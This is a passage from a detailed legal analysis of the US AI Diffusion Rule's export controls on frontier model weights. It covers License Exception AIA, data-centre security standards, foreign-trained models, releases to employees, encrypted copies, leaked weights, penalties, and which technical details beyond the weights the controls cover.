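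It is also unclear whether the security condition applied inside the listed countries. Gibson Dunn told clients that these countries would generally face no restrictions on access to weights. BIS gave this view some support in the preamble, where it said it would impose security conditions on storage in places with a heightened risk of diversion. But the regulation made weights eligible for the exception "subject to the additional requirements in paragraph (a)(3)", and the secure facility is one of those requirements. On that wording, a data centre in Ireland had to meet the same security standards as one in Kenya.

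The exception involved little paperwork. An exporter of chips had to obtain a signed certification from the buyer and, for very large orders, send it to BIS. BIS did not require a certification for weights, so the exporter itself had to make sure the facility was secure and keep records of its use of the exception.

### What made a facility secure

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the security standards BIS wrote for data-centre operators seeking "validated end user" status, which would let them import large numbers of chips. For weights sent under License Exception AIA, the facility had to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, whether or not its operator had validated status. BIS set the compliance date for these three paragraphs at 15 January 2026, eight months after the date for the rest of the rule. During those months, an exporter could probably have used the exception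 for a facility that was still being upgraded.

Paragraph 14 covers the building and its computer systems. The data centre had to follow NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, at the FedRAMP High level, which US agencies require of cloud services that hold their most sensitive unclassified data. It also had to adopt nine further measures from the catalogue. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The operator also needed ways to detect tampering and prevent the seizure of chips. The server core could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

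Paragraph 15, on cybersecurity, set specific rules for covered weights. The operator had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, work out the rate at which each one needed to send data, and cap its output at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API secured against extraction.

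A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up two bytes, fills a two-terabyte file. Anyone who could send out 127 kilobytes a second could copy the whole file in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). That rate is about 32,000 tokens of text a second, which a popular chatbot could easily produce. The developer could still have offered the chatbot through a secured API, but it could not have given an engineer a general-purpose login with the same output rate.

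Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access to the facility or its systems and to run a programme to detect insider threats. The operator had to check people with unescorted access against US sanctions lists, and could not consider anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for companies headquartered in those places needed additional vetting.

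These criteria concern a person's past employers, not their citizenship. They would not have excluded a Chinese citizen who had worked only for private companies in California, though the separate rules on releases to foreign employees also applied.

### Models trained outside the United States

US export law would not ordinarily cover a model that a Korean company trained in Korea. BIS extended its jurisdiction to such models through § 734.9(l), a foreign direct product rule. Such rules apply US export law to items made abroad using US technology. BIS in effect treated the data centre as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product.

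The rule applied if the weights met the definition in ECCN 4E091 and the developer had produced them outside the United States using advanced chips or computers that were subject to the EAR. The chips could be foreign-made, because BIS had already claimed jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology or software. Most of the world's advanced chips depend on such technology, and Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models trained at this scale would fall outside the rule.

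The weights of a model trained on controlled chips remained subject to US law even if the developer then fine-tuned or quantised the model on uncontrolled ones. Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely.

WilmerHale also read the rule as applying when a developer used controlled chips only to fine-tune or quantise a model it had trained on other chips. BIS's note to the rule is worded loosely enough to support this reading, but only if the resulting model met the definition in 4E091.

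Weights that came under US law in this way did not always need a licence. BIS applied the same licence requirement, review policy and exception to them as to American weights. A developer that kept its weights on its own servers in the country where it had trained them made no export, reexport or in-country transfer, so it needed no licence.

The rule would have been hard to enforce. Gibson Dunn argued that BIS had been writing foreign direct product rules faster than it could enforce them abroad, and doubted whether foreign developers would learn of this one or comply with it. A company with no US business and no need for more US chips would have had little reason to apply for a licence. BIS had more influence over data-centre operators with validated status, because it could revoke that status and deny them chips if they broke its conditions, which included limits on where they could store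 covered weights.

### Red flag 28: cloud providers and their customers

The licence requirement left a gap inside the United States. Suppose an Indian company sets up a subsidiary in California, and the subsidiary rents computing power from a US cloud provider to train a covered model. No export takes place when the provider hands over the finished weights in California. The subsidiary can then send the file to its parent in seconds, even though that is an export for which BIS would presume to deny a licence.

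BIS dealt with this through a "red flag", a circumstance that should make a company ask questions before proceeding with a transaction. Red flag 28 applied to any provider about to help train a covered model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that if the customer exported the weights illegally, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation.

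In the preamble, BIS discussed this as a problem with US subsidiaries of foreign companies. The red flag is worded more broadly, covering any customer headquartered in a country not on the list.

The red flag did not forbid the training. Data centres that had bought their chips under License Exception AIA, however, had promised not to rent computing power to companies from outside the listed countries for training covered models. Validated operators had to accept a similar restriction. In the example above, the US provider could have trained the model as long as it asked about exports. An Irish data centre using chips bought under the exception would have needed permission from BIS if the Indian parent was the customer.

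### Use through apps and APIs

Foreign customers could still use a covered model on its developer's servers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had placed "no new restrictions" on access through apps and APIs. A bank in Brazil, for example, could send questions to a covered model in Virginia and receive answers.

BIS made the same distinction in its conditions for validated data centres. Their operators needed permission to train a covered model outside the listed countries, or for a company headquartered outside them. But they could offer API access to models and rent out computing power for inference (running a model that has already been trained). BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

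BIS had ruled out only new restrictions. Existing sanctions and the controls in part 744 still applied, so a developer could not assume it could serve every customer. In June 2026, the order to Anthropic raised the question of whether the government could restrict hosted access under its other export control powers.

### Three companies

Suppose a US laboratory wants to store a covered model in its own data centre in Ireland. Copying the weights there is an export, so § 742.6(a)(13) requires a licence. If an Irish subsidiary receives the weights, the laboratory can use License Exception AIA instead of applying for a licence, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in the United States and Ireland is not a D:5 country. The data centre must meet the security standards by 15 January 2026. If it does not, the laboratory needs a licence, which BIS would probably grant.

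The answer is the same if the laboratory stores the weights in its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates are neither a listed country nor in Country Group D:5, according to the lists given by Gibson Dunn and Trade Compliance Resource Hub. Because the recipient is still an American company, the exception applies if the facility is secure. An insecure facility would be a bigger problem there than in Ireland. The regulation contains no presumption of denial for an American end user, but BIS said in the preamble that it would presume denial for destinations not on the list, so an officer could not have been confident of getting a licence.

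If an Emirati company is to receive the weights, however, the exception is unavailable and BIS would presume denial. The answer is less clear if the laboratory keeps ownership of the weights but rents servers from an Emirati cloud company. For this exception, BIS defined the "ultimate consignee" as the owner of the items, which suggests that the laboratory would count as the recipient. But paragraph (a)(3) refers to the company "obtaining" the weights, and a cloud company whose staff could read the file might well count as obtaining them. The laboratory would have been wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion first.

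Now suppose an Indian company trained a covered model in Mumbai on US-designed chips. The foreign direct product rule puts the weights under US law, although no American took part in the training. What the company may do with them depends mainly on who receives them:

| What the Indian company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on its own servers in India | No licence needed, because there is no transfer |
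| Gives a copy to another Indian company in India | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Copies them to its own data centre in France | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Sends them to a French company in France | No application needed if the facility is secure |
| Sends them to a French company's data centre in Brazil | No application needed if the facility is secure |
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an API | No new restrictions |
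| Publishes the weights online | No licence needed |

If the developer were French instead, it could copy the weights to its own secure data centres in France, Brazil or India under the exception. It would still need a licence to give them to an Indian customer, and BIS would presume denial, just as it would for an American developer.

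## What employees could have done with the weights themselves

The second sentence of § 742.6(a)(13) would have let a US AI company give most of its foreign staff access to covered weights. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provided that the licence requirements for weights "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports for 'permanent regular employees'" of certain companies. The company, or its ultimate parent, had to be headquartered in a listed allied country. A Brazilian engineer with a permanent job at such a company in San Francisco could have opened a covered model's weights. Without that sentence, her employer would have needed a licence, because giving her access would have counted as an export to Brazil.

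### Which foreign colleagues the exclusion covered

This exclusion applied regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a US laboratory could have examined the weights as freely as a Canadian. BIS treats some other technologies differently, as § 742.6 in eCFR's *Regional stability* shows. For advanced chip technology, it lifts the regional-stability licence requirement for all deemed exports, whoever the employer is. For some quantum and chipmaking technology, it generally lifts the requirement only for people from outside the D:5 countries and a second group, D:1, which includes China and Russia.

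What employees could do with the weights would have depended on their employer and the terms of their job. BIS did not explain why it chose these criteria, but it did assess that developers already held their most advanced weights closely. A test based on nationality would also have shut many researchers out of their own projects.

A laboratory would still have needed a licence to show the weights to an Iranian, Syrian or North Korean citizen on a work visa, even a permanent employee. The exclusion lifted only the requirements in paragraph (a)(13), and BIS separately controlled weights for those three countries on anti-terrorism grounds. The restrictions on particular people and end uses in part 744 of the EAR also still applied.

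A person's country, for this purpose, is the most recent one in which they became a citizen or permanent resident. This rule is in § 734.13, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* reproduces along with the other general provisions on releases. An engineer who was born in Tehran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. One who holds a US green card is not a foreign person at all, so no deemed export takes place. (In June 2026 the government's order to Anthropic cut off the company's foreign employees too, without any such exclusion.)

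### Contract workers, interns and visiting researchers

BIS took its definition of a permanent employee from § 734.20(d)(2), a general provision that it had written in 2016 for releases outside the United States. A person qualifies by working for the company permanently, which the definition equates with "not less than a year". A contract worker can also qualify by meeting all of these conditions:

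- The worker has a long-term contract and works at the company's premises or wherever the company assigns them.
- The company directs the work and sets the worker's schedule and duties.
- The worker works full time for the company and for nobody else.
- The worker signs a certification not to disclose the company's confidential information.

A staffing agency that supplies the worker can have no other role in the work and can't have access to controlled technology without its own authorisation.

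It is unclear whether a new employee had to wait a year to qualify. The more natural reading is that the job has to be meant to last at least a year, so someone with an open-ended contract would qualify on the first day. But in the exclusion for quantum and chipmaking technology, BIS wrote that existing staff did not have to be permanent and regular employees, "e.g., they may be newly hired". This suggests that BIS thought a new recruit might not meet the definition. A cautious company would have asked BIS before giving a foreign recruit access.

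A foreign student on a three-month internship would not have qualified on either reading. A researcher on a fixed one-year contract probably would have qualified by the end of the year at the latest. Freelance testers who also worked for other clients would have failed the third condition, even if they had tested the company's models for years.

BIS described the exclusion more broadly in the preamble, as covering "persons employed by" companies from the listed countries. That wording would have included a paid intern. But the regulation prevails over the preamble, so a company that relied on the broader description would have taken a risk.

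Whether the exclusion covered a visiting researcher depended on who employed them. The employer could be any entity based in a listed country and did not have to be the company that held the weights. A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore have shown its weights to a German citizen with a permanent post at Stanford, or to a US cloud company's foreign engineers who maintained the laboratory's servers. It would have needed a licence to show them to a Brazilian visitor who worked for a university in São Paulo, or to a foreign doctoral student with no job.

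A visitor's plan to publish her findings would not have changed this. The EAR do not apply to technology that results from fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. But BIS added a note that this exclusion does not cover controlled technology released to a researcher so that she can do the research. The closed weights she studied would therefore have been subject to export controls even if her paper was not.

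The exclusion did not cover staff of companies headquartered outside the listed countries. Suppose an Indian company had a branch office in California that worked on a covered model. US citizens and green-card holders in the office could have used the weights, but every other employee, including a British citizen, would have needed a licence. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial because the company was headquartered in India.

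The answer might change if the office were a separate subsidiary with its own headquarters in California. The exclusion requires a headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country, so on a literal reading the subsidiary's permanent staff would qualify. In the preamble, BIS ruled out a similar reading of License Exception AIA, but it described this exclusion with the same "or" as the regulation.

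### Why the exclusion did not cover sending weights abroad

The exclusion lifts the licence requirement only for deemed exports and deemed reexports, so it does not cover shipping or transmitting technology out of the country, which is an ordinary export under § 734.13 whoever receives it. The Brazilian engineer could study the weights in San Francisco, but neither she nor an American colleague on holiday in São Paulo could email them to their own account and open them there.

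The company could have moved weights abroad under License Exception AIA, but only to a facility that met BIS's security standards, and an employee's laptop would not have met them.

The exclusion did help at a company's foreign offices. If a US laboratory lawfully kept weights in Dublin, an Indian citizen with a permanent job there could have examined them. An Irish colleague would not have needed the exclusion, because a deemed reexport is a release to someone from a country other than the one where the release takes place.

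A company based outside the listed countries would have had to use other parts of § 734.20. For example, a Swiss company with a licence to hold covered weights in Zurich could have shown them to a permanent employee with only German citizenship, because Germany and Switzerland both belong to Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners. For an employee from outside that group, the company would have had to meet further conditions, for example by combining a non-disclosure agreement with screening for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries, such as regular travel, a home or a business relationship there. BIS wrote that nationality does not in itself bar a person, but it presumes a risk of diversion if an employee has such contacts.

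### What counts as a release

Under § 734.15, a person releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or by exchanging it with a foreign person in speech or writing. For weights, the inspection has to reveal the learned numbers. A visitor who walks past the servers sees none of them, and a foreign intern who chats with the model learns what it can do but not its parameters. However, a colleague who opens a saved copy of the model for her in a debugging tool, or sends her the file, releases the weights.

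ECCN 4E091 applied to a model's "parameters" and set no minimum number. A researcher studying how a model works might put a few hundred values on a shared screen or paste twenty into a message, and read literally, the control could cover both. BIS would have had little reason to pursue such a case, because nobody could rebuild a trillion-parameter model from twenty values. Revealing several complete layers would have been more serious, and a company would have needed its own rule about how much employees could share.

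A release happens when someone uses their permission to open a file, not when they receive it, because until then nobody has revealed anything. Under § 734.15(b), causing a release "to yourself or another person" requires the same authorisation as an export to that person. A foreign intern who borrowed a colleague's login and opened the weights would therefore have been responsible for the release to herself.

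### Carrying and storing encrypted copies

An employee can send, carry or store controlled technology abroad without exporting it if the technology stays encrypted. Section 734.18(a)(5) sets four conditions:

- The technology is not classified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, so that it is never in readable form between the sender and the recipient (or their secure networks within their own countries), and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
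- The encryption meets a US government standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the technology in a D:5 country.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so an employee could have flown to Paris with an encrypted copy of the weights on her laptop. She could not have taken the laptop to Beijing, because China is a D:5 country and keeping the file there would count as intentional storage. Data that passes through China on the internet does not count as stored there.

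This provision is much less useful for weights than for documents because, in practice, someone has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. If the employee in Paris decrypted the file and showed it to a French friend, she would have released the weights and needed authorisation.

The answer is less clear if she was a US citizen and opened the file alone in her hotel room. No foreign person would have seen the weights, so there would have been no release under § 734.15. But her laptop would have held a readable copy outside the United States, and § 734.18 exempts only encrypted copies. BIS could reasonably have called that an export.

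Encryption would have been more useful for storage. Under § 734.18(c), being able to access a properly encrypted file does not count as a release. Foreign administrators at a data centre could have maintained disks that held encrypted weights, as long as nobody gave them the key.

### Handing over passwords and keys

If an employee had sent an encrypted file of the weights to London and then sent the key, sending the file would not have been an export, but sending the key would have been a violation. Under § 734.19 of the EAR, a person who needs authorisation to transfer technology needs comparable authorisation to transfer passwords, keys or similar means of entry ("access information") if they know that this would lead to an unauthorised release.

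Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Suppose a colleague on holiday in Brazil asks for the password to the server that holds the weights. An employee who sends it and deliberately doesn't ask why could well have the necessary knowledge. An employee doesn't have that knowledge if they give a foreign contractor a password in the honest and reasonable belief that it opens only a test system.

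### The cases

The table assumes that the model falls under ECCN 4E091, that the employee works for a US laboratory, and that nobody involved is on a list of restricted parties. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

| What the employee does | Result under the weight control |
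|---|---|
| Opens the weights in San Francisco with a Chinese citizen who has a permanent job at the laboratory | No licence needed |
| Opens them in San Francisco with a French summer intern on a student visa | Licence needed |
| Opens them in San Francisco with an Iranian citizen on a work visa | Licence needed, even for a permanent employee |
| Carries an encrypted copy to Paris and leaves it encrypted | Not an export |
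| Carries an unencrypted copy to Paris | Licence needed |
| Carries any copy to Beijing | Licence needed |
| Logs in from Lisbon and starts a training run in Oregon | No licence needed if no weights leave the United States |
| Logs in from Lisbon and downloads the weights | Licence needed |
| Sends the weights to a journalist in London | Licence needed |
| Sends them to the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office | No application needed if the recipient's facility is secure; otherwise licence needed |
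| Sends them to someone in China | Licence needed, and BIS would almost certainly refuse |
| Gives them to a US official in Washington | Not an export |

Whether an employee who logs in from abroad exports the weights depends on what data leaves the United States. An engineer in Lisbon can start a training run and watch the model's error rate fall without taking any weights out of the country. If she prints one layer's values on her screen, she has sent those values to Portugal. If she downloads the whole file, she has plainly exported it, whatever her citizenship and even if she is a permanent employee.

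A newspaper in London would have met the location conditions of License Exception AIA, because Britain was a listed country. It would have failed the storage condition unless it had a data centre with annual outside audits, dedicated devices and a guard patrol. The employee could have applied for a licence, and BIS had promised a presumption of approval for listed countries. But BIS would have examined the newspaper's security, and by applying, the employee would have revealed the planned leak to the government.

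One other argument rested on § 734.7, which treats material as published when someone submits it to a newspaper's editors intending it to become public if they accept it. An employee who sent the weights to an editor in the hope that the newspaper would post the whole file might have relied on this. The argument would have failed if the employee wanted the newspaper only to examine the weights and write about them, which is the more likely case.

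The result could be different if the journalist was in the United States. Under § 734.18(a)(2), giving technology to someone in the country who is not a foreign person is not an export. An employee who handed the weights to an American reporter in New York would not have broken this control, although her employer could have sued her. The exclusion might also have covered a British reporter who inspected the weights while visiting San Francisco, if she had a permanent job at a London newspaper. BIS surely had AI companies' own staff in mind, but it did not limit the exclusion to them.

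The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office could probably have received weights under License Exception AIA. The exception refers to "entities" rather than companies, and their headquarters are in London and Brussels, both in listed countries. Either could also have kept the weights in a secure facility in Luxembourg, which is not on the list.

The exception did not require the exporter to own the weights. An employee who sent them to a secure government facility without her employer's permission might therefore have complied with the weight control while breaking her contract and trade secret law. Relying on this reading without advice from BIS would have been unwise.

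Handing weights to a US official in Washington is not an export if the official is not a foreign person. Trade secret law also protects someone who gives a secret to an official in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither rule would have helped an employee who also sent the weights to a friend abroad.

If the official worked at a US embassy, sending the weights there would have been an export. BIS said in its preamble that License Exception AIA was the only exception for weights, but the regulation is less clear. In § 740.2(a)(9)(ii), BIS listed the exceptions that remained possible for sending weights to certain higher-risk destinations, including part of GOV, an exception for government use, and part of TMP, an exception for temporary exports. The listed part of GOV concerns the US government's own agencies and staff, so it might have covered the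 embassy. Given the preamble, an employee would have needed BIS to confirm this.

No such route existed for a private recipient in China. License Exception AIA excludes D:5 countries, including China, and encrypting the file does not help if the recipient will store it there.

### If an employee posted the weights online

Suppose an employee posts the weights of a covered model on a public website without permission. If the weights then count as published, the EAR no longer apply to them and people can download and share them without a licence. If not, anyone who sends a copy abroad may be exporting a controlled item, even though the file is available worldwide.

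The definition of "published" in § 734.7 does not specify who has to make the technology available to the public. When BIS was revising the definition in 2015, a commenter pointed out that it did not seem to address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), but added that "other laws and regulations" addressed such cases.

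Other commenters called internet posting a loophole and warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS answered that technology published as described in § 734.7 is still not subject to the EAR. It did not say whether this included stolen technology.

The wording of the definition favours treating leaked weights as published. It depends on whether the public can get the information and pass it on, and both are true of a file on an open website. Copyright doesn't prevent this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has explained that copyright is not a relevant restriction. When BIS wants to keep control of something that is already public, it writes an explicit exception, as it has for some encryption software and for files used to make guns, but it wrote none for weights.

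A 2015 State Department proposal supports the same conclusion. Under the proposed rule, weapons data released without government authorisation would not have entered the public domain. Thirty commenters wrote to BIS to oppose a provision of the State Department's definition, and BIS noted that its own definition had no corresponding provision.

However, BIS expressly agreed that the definition does not address posting by someone other than the owner, so it is hard to argue that the definition settles the matter in the leaker's favour. A trade secret's owner also does not consent to its further dissemination, and BIS could have argued that the owner's confidentiality terms were still restrictions. BIS wrote in the security standards for data centres that they did not prevent "intentional publication" of weights. That phrase may imply that theft is different, but it applies only to those standards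 and does not specify whose intention counts.

The consequences would also have given BIS a reason to resist treating a leak as publication. The company's own fine-tuned versions of the model would have become exempt too, provided the extra training stayed within the limit in Note 1 to the entry. The leaked model might also have raised the training threshold for everyone under Note 2. If it was the best published model in the world, and matching it with published methods took at least 3 × 10^26 operations, one employee's leak would have removed every closed model trained with fewer operations than that from the control.

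Whether the upload itself is an export depends partly on where the server is. Uploading the weights to a server in Germany sends them out of the United States, but if the server is in Virginia, they leave only when someone abroad downloads them. For encryption software, § 734.17 treats making the code available for people abroad to download as an export unless the person takes adequate precautions. BIS has no equivalent rule for weights, which suggests that posting them on a US server is not an export in itself.

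BIS allowed developers to publish their own weights online without a licence, so an upload to a foreign server can't always require one. If an unauthorised posting also counts as publication, the employee's upload is probably lawful under the EAR. If it doesn't, uploading to Germany is an unlicensed export. The law is as unsettled for the upload as it is for the leaked file.

The employee's legal position would have been much weaker for anything she did before posting the weights. If she first sent the file to a friend in Toronto, or kept a readable copy on a private server in Germany, she would have exported unpublished weights, and posting them later would not have undone the export. Whether or not she violated the EAR, she could also have been prosecuted under federal law for stealing a trade secret, which carries up to ten years in prison.

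### Penalties for individuals

The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department adjusts the $300,000 limit for inflation, and raised it to $374,474 in January 2025. BIS can also ban a person from taking part in exports, which could make it hard for them to work for a company that depends on controlled chips.

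The value-based limit could be far higher for weights. If BIS valued a leaked model at $100 million, the maximum fine would be $200 million. It is unclear how BIS would value a file that an employee gave away, but the cost of training the model would be an obvious place to start.

BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving that the person knew about the violation. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier export statute. An engineer who showed weights to a foreign intern, mistakenly believing the intern was a permanent employee, could therefore have been fined. Some violations do require proof of knowledge, such as giving someone a password under § 734.19.

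A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that they knew which regulation it broke. An employee who sincerely believed that posting weights online counted as publishing them might have had a defence to a criminal charge, but could still have faced a civil fine if a court disagreed.

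The rule made no exception for whistleblowers, so an employee who sent weights abroad to expose a danger needed the same authorisation as anyone else.

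## Sharing technical details without the weights

ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's parameters. It would not have required an employee to get a licence before emailing a contact abroad a covered model's design, its training code and a list of its failures. Other parts of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) might still have restricted the email, depending on its content, its recipient and what the sender knew about how the information would be used.

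### What the entry left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Developers decide on a model's architecture, training code and mix of data themselves, so none of these is a learned value. The same goes for hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights. Evaluation results are measurements of a trained model, and incident reports and security documents describe events and precautions. None of this material contained anything that 4E091 controlled unless somebody had pasted weights into it. (A security document that listed passwords could have fallen under the separate rule on access information.)

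The layout of the control list supports this reading. BIS often pairs an entry for equipment with entries for the software and know-how needed to make it. The entry for advanced AI computers, 4A090, refers readers to 4D090 for software and 4E001 for technology. In 4E091, the line for related controls reads "N/A". Entry 4E001 does not cover know-how for weights either, because it applies to know-how for equipment and software, and BIS had classed weights as technology.

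BIS reasoned that a hostile country with only the architecture and "ancillary code" could neither use the model nor train new weights without a large supply of chips. This argument is strongest for a country with few chips. A company that already has a large cluster could gain a lot from a better training method. BIS knew this, and its security standards required data centres to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" at the same high level as weights. But the standards applied to data centres, and did not make it an export violation for an employee to email the techniques abroad. They are reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI policy.

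BIS did not say why it didn't extend the control to training methods. Such a control would have been hard to define, since no count of operations separates an important training method from a trivial one. It would also have been hard to enforce, because researchers still know the methods when they change jobs.

A checkpoint often includes running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide its next adjustments. It is unclear whether these count as "learned", because they arise during training but the model does not use them to produce answers. The question would rarely have mattered, because developers normally save them in the same file as the weights. Researchers who study how models work often share activations, the intermediate results that a model calculates for a particular prompt. Activations are easier to classify because they are not learned values.

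### Parts, copies and imitations

**A fraction of the weights.** BIS set no minimum number of parameters, so an employee could not have avoided the control by sending a model one layer at a time. Arguing that a single layer is useless by itself would not have helped, because BIS did not limit 4E091 to information required for the controlled item. It does set that limit in 4E001, where it controls technology "according to the General Technology Note".

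A compressed copy of a controlled model would probably still have been controlled. Quantising a two-terabyte model from two bytes per parameter to half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes by rounding the numbers that training produced. For models trained abroad, a BIS note rules out the argument that rounding takes the weights outside the control, which it says includes models modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The note does not mention American models, but BIS is unlikely to have controlled compressed foreign models while exempting American ones.

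Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Suppose one layer of a covered model has a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million. The developer trains two smaller grids, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000, and adds their product to the original grid. The two smaller grids hold 320,000 weights, about 0.3% as many as the layer.

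The numbers in an adapter are learned values, but 4E091 applied only to the parameters of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. An adapter meets that test if it counts as part of the large model, but probably not if it counts as a separate model, because its own training takes far fewer operations. The first reading fits the text better, because BIS counted fine-tuning as part of a model's training and an adapter produces nothing without the model it modifies. But an adapter is of little use to someone who doesn't have the original weights, so a company could reasonably have asked BIS for a classification. An adapter for an open model would almost always have been exempt, since training one takes far fewer operations than the limit for fine-tuning published weights.

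**The difference between two versions.** Suppose a developer subtracts every weight in version 1 of a model from the matching weight in version 2 and saves the results. Anyone with version 1 can add them back to get version 2 exactly. Because the file records what the later training changed, its contents are probably "learned" values, and it would have been controlled if version 2 was. The case would have been clearest if version 1 was an open model and version 2 a closed one trained well past the fine-tuning limit, because anyone could then have rebuilt the controlled model from the file and a free download. The file is nearly useless without version 1, but BIS did not make the control depend on what the recipient already had.

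**Outputs used to train an imitation.** A model's answers are not parameters, so an employee could have sent a million of them to a foreign developer without a licence under 4E091. BIS addressed imitation at a later stage, through the rule that sometimes counted the original model's training operations toward the imitation's total.

Customers who collected the answers through an API were also outside the control. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position assumes the users cannot download the software and do not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. An answer containing unpublished design details for a controlled chip could therefore have needed a licence because of those details.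 If somebody used enough answers to calculate some of the model's actual weights, those numbers would have counted as parameters.

### EAR99 and the entries for other technology

An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the control list is classified as EAR99. An unpublished training recipe written in San Francisco would normally fall into this class. Some documents might not count as technology, which the EAR define roughly as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. For example, a memo recording that managers released a model even though it had failed a test would not help anyone build a model.

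EAR99 technology can go to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, organisations on restricted-party lists, and certain end uses. These restrictions applied to AI know-how before January 2025, and the repeal of 4E091 did not remove them.

A technical document can also contain information that falls under another entry on the list. For AI companies, the most obvious case is chip technology, since some of them design their own chips. ECCN 4E001 covers know-how for developing or producing advanced AI computers, and 3E001 does the same for the chips. For those computers, 4E001 excludes know-how for "use", so it does not cover instructions for running a training job on a cluster.

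Under the AI Diffusion Rule, chip technology would have needed a licence or an exception everywhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies. It also created § 744.24, which applies when an exporter knows that chips or their associated technology will be used in a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A recipe for training a language model is not chip technology, so neither the new country list nor § 744.24 affects it.

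Safety tests can produce controlled information too. Laboratories test whether their models can hack into computers, and 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software" (roughly, tools that defeat a computer's defences to take data or control it). A report that explains how a model built a working attack might be covered. BIS exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", so people can share such details with those responsible for fixing the problem. A licence exception called ACE also allows exports of the technology to all but a few embargoed countries, subject to conditions. Tests of biological knowledge raise similar concerns because the control list covers technology for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. A transcript in which a model gives unpublished laboratory instructions could be controlled even though the model's score is not.

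### Part 744 and the policy statement of May 2025

Part 744 of the EAR contains catch-all controls. They can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, if the exporter knows it will go to a prohibited use. These uses include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and work for the military-intelligence organisations of certain countries, including China.

Part 744 also restricts what a "US person" may do to support such uses, even if the person sends nothing that is subject to the EAR. For this purpose, a US person includes anyone in the United States. A Brazilian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a US person when she advises somebody abroad, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled technology.

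On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how these controls apply to AI training. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), it determined that access to advanced chips for training models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in D:5 countries and Macau. It warned that the following activities may need a licence when a person knows that the model will serve such a use or user:

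- sending advanced chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
- transferring chips that are already abroad for the same purpose
- as a US person, providing any support, or performing "any contract, service, or employment", that may assist such training

Only the warning about support applies to somebody who shares know-how but no hardware. The condition about weapons and military intelligence limits this warning, because BIS put it in the sentence that introduces the whole list, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises it in the same way. BIS did not repeat the condition in the item on support, so that item, read alone, could mean that Americans need a licence to help any Chinese company train any model. An engineer who helped a Chinese retailer train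 a shopping assistant would not ordinarily need a licence under this policy.

Lawyers agreed that the guidance was not regulation but thought it would still matter. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described the documents BIS issued that day as setting new standards for what exporters should know and check. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* went further and argued that the documents "confer 'knowledge'" that can trigger licence requirements.

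That argument is more persuasive against a chip seller who ignores a specific warning sign than against an employee who emails a former colleague. BIS said only that AI training in these countries has the potential to serve military intelligence, and knowledge requires a high probability. The employee's position would be much worse if the recipient had advertised its contracts with an intelligence service. BIS also repeated that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

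### A memo to a foreign regulator

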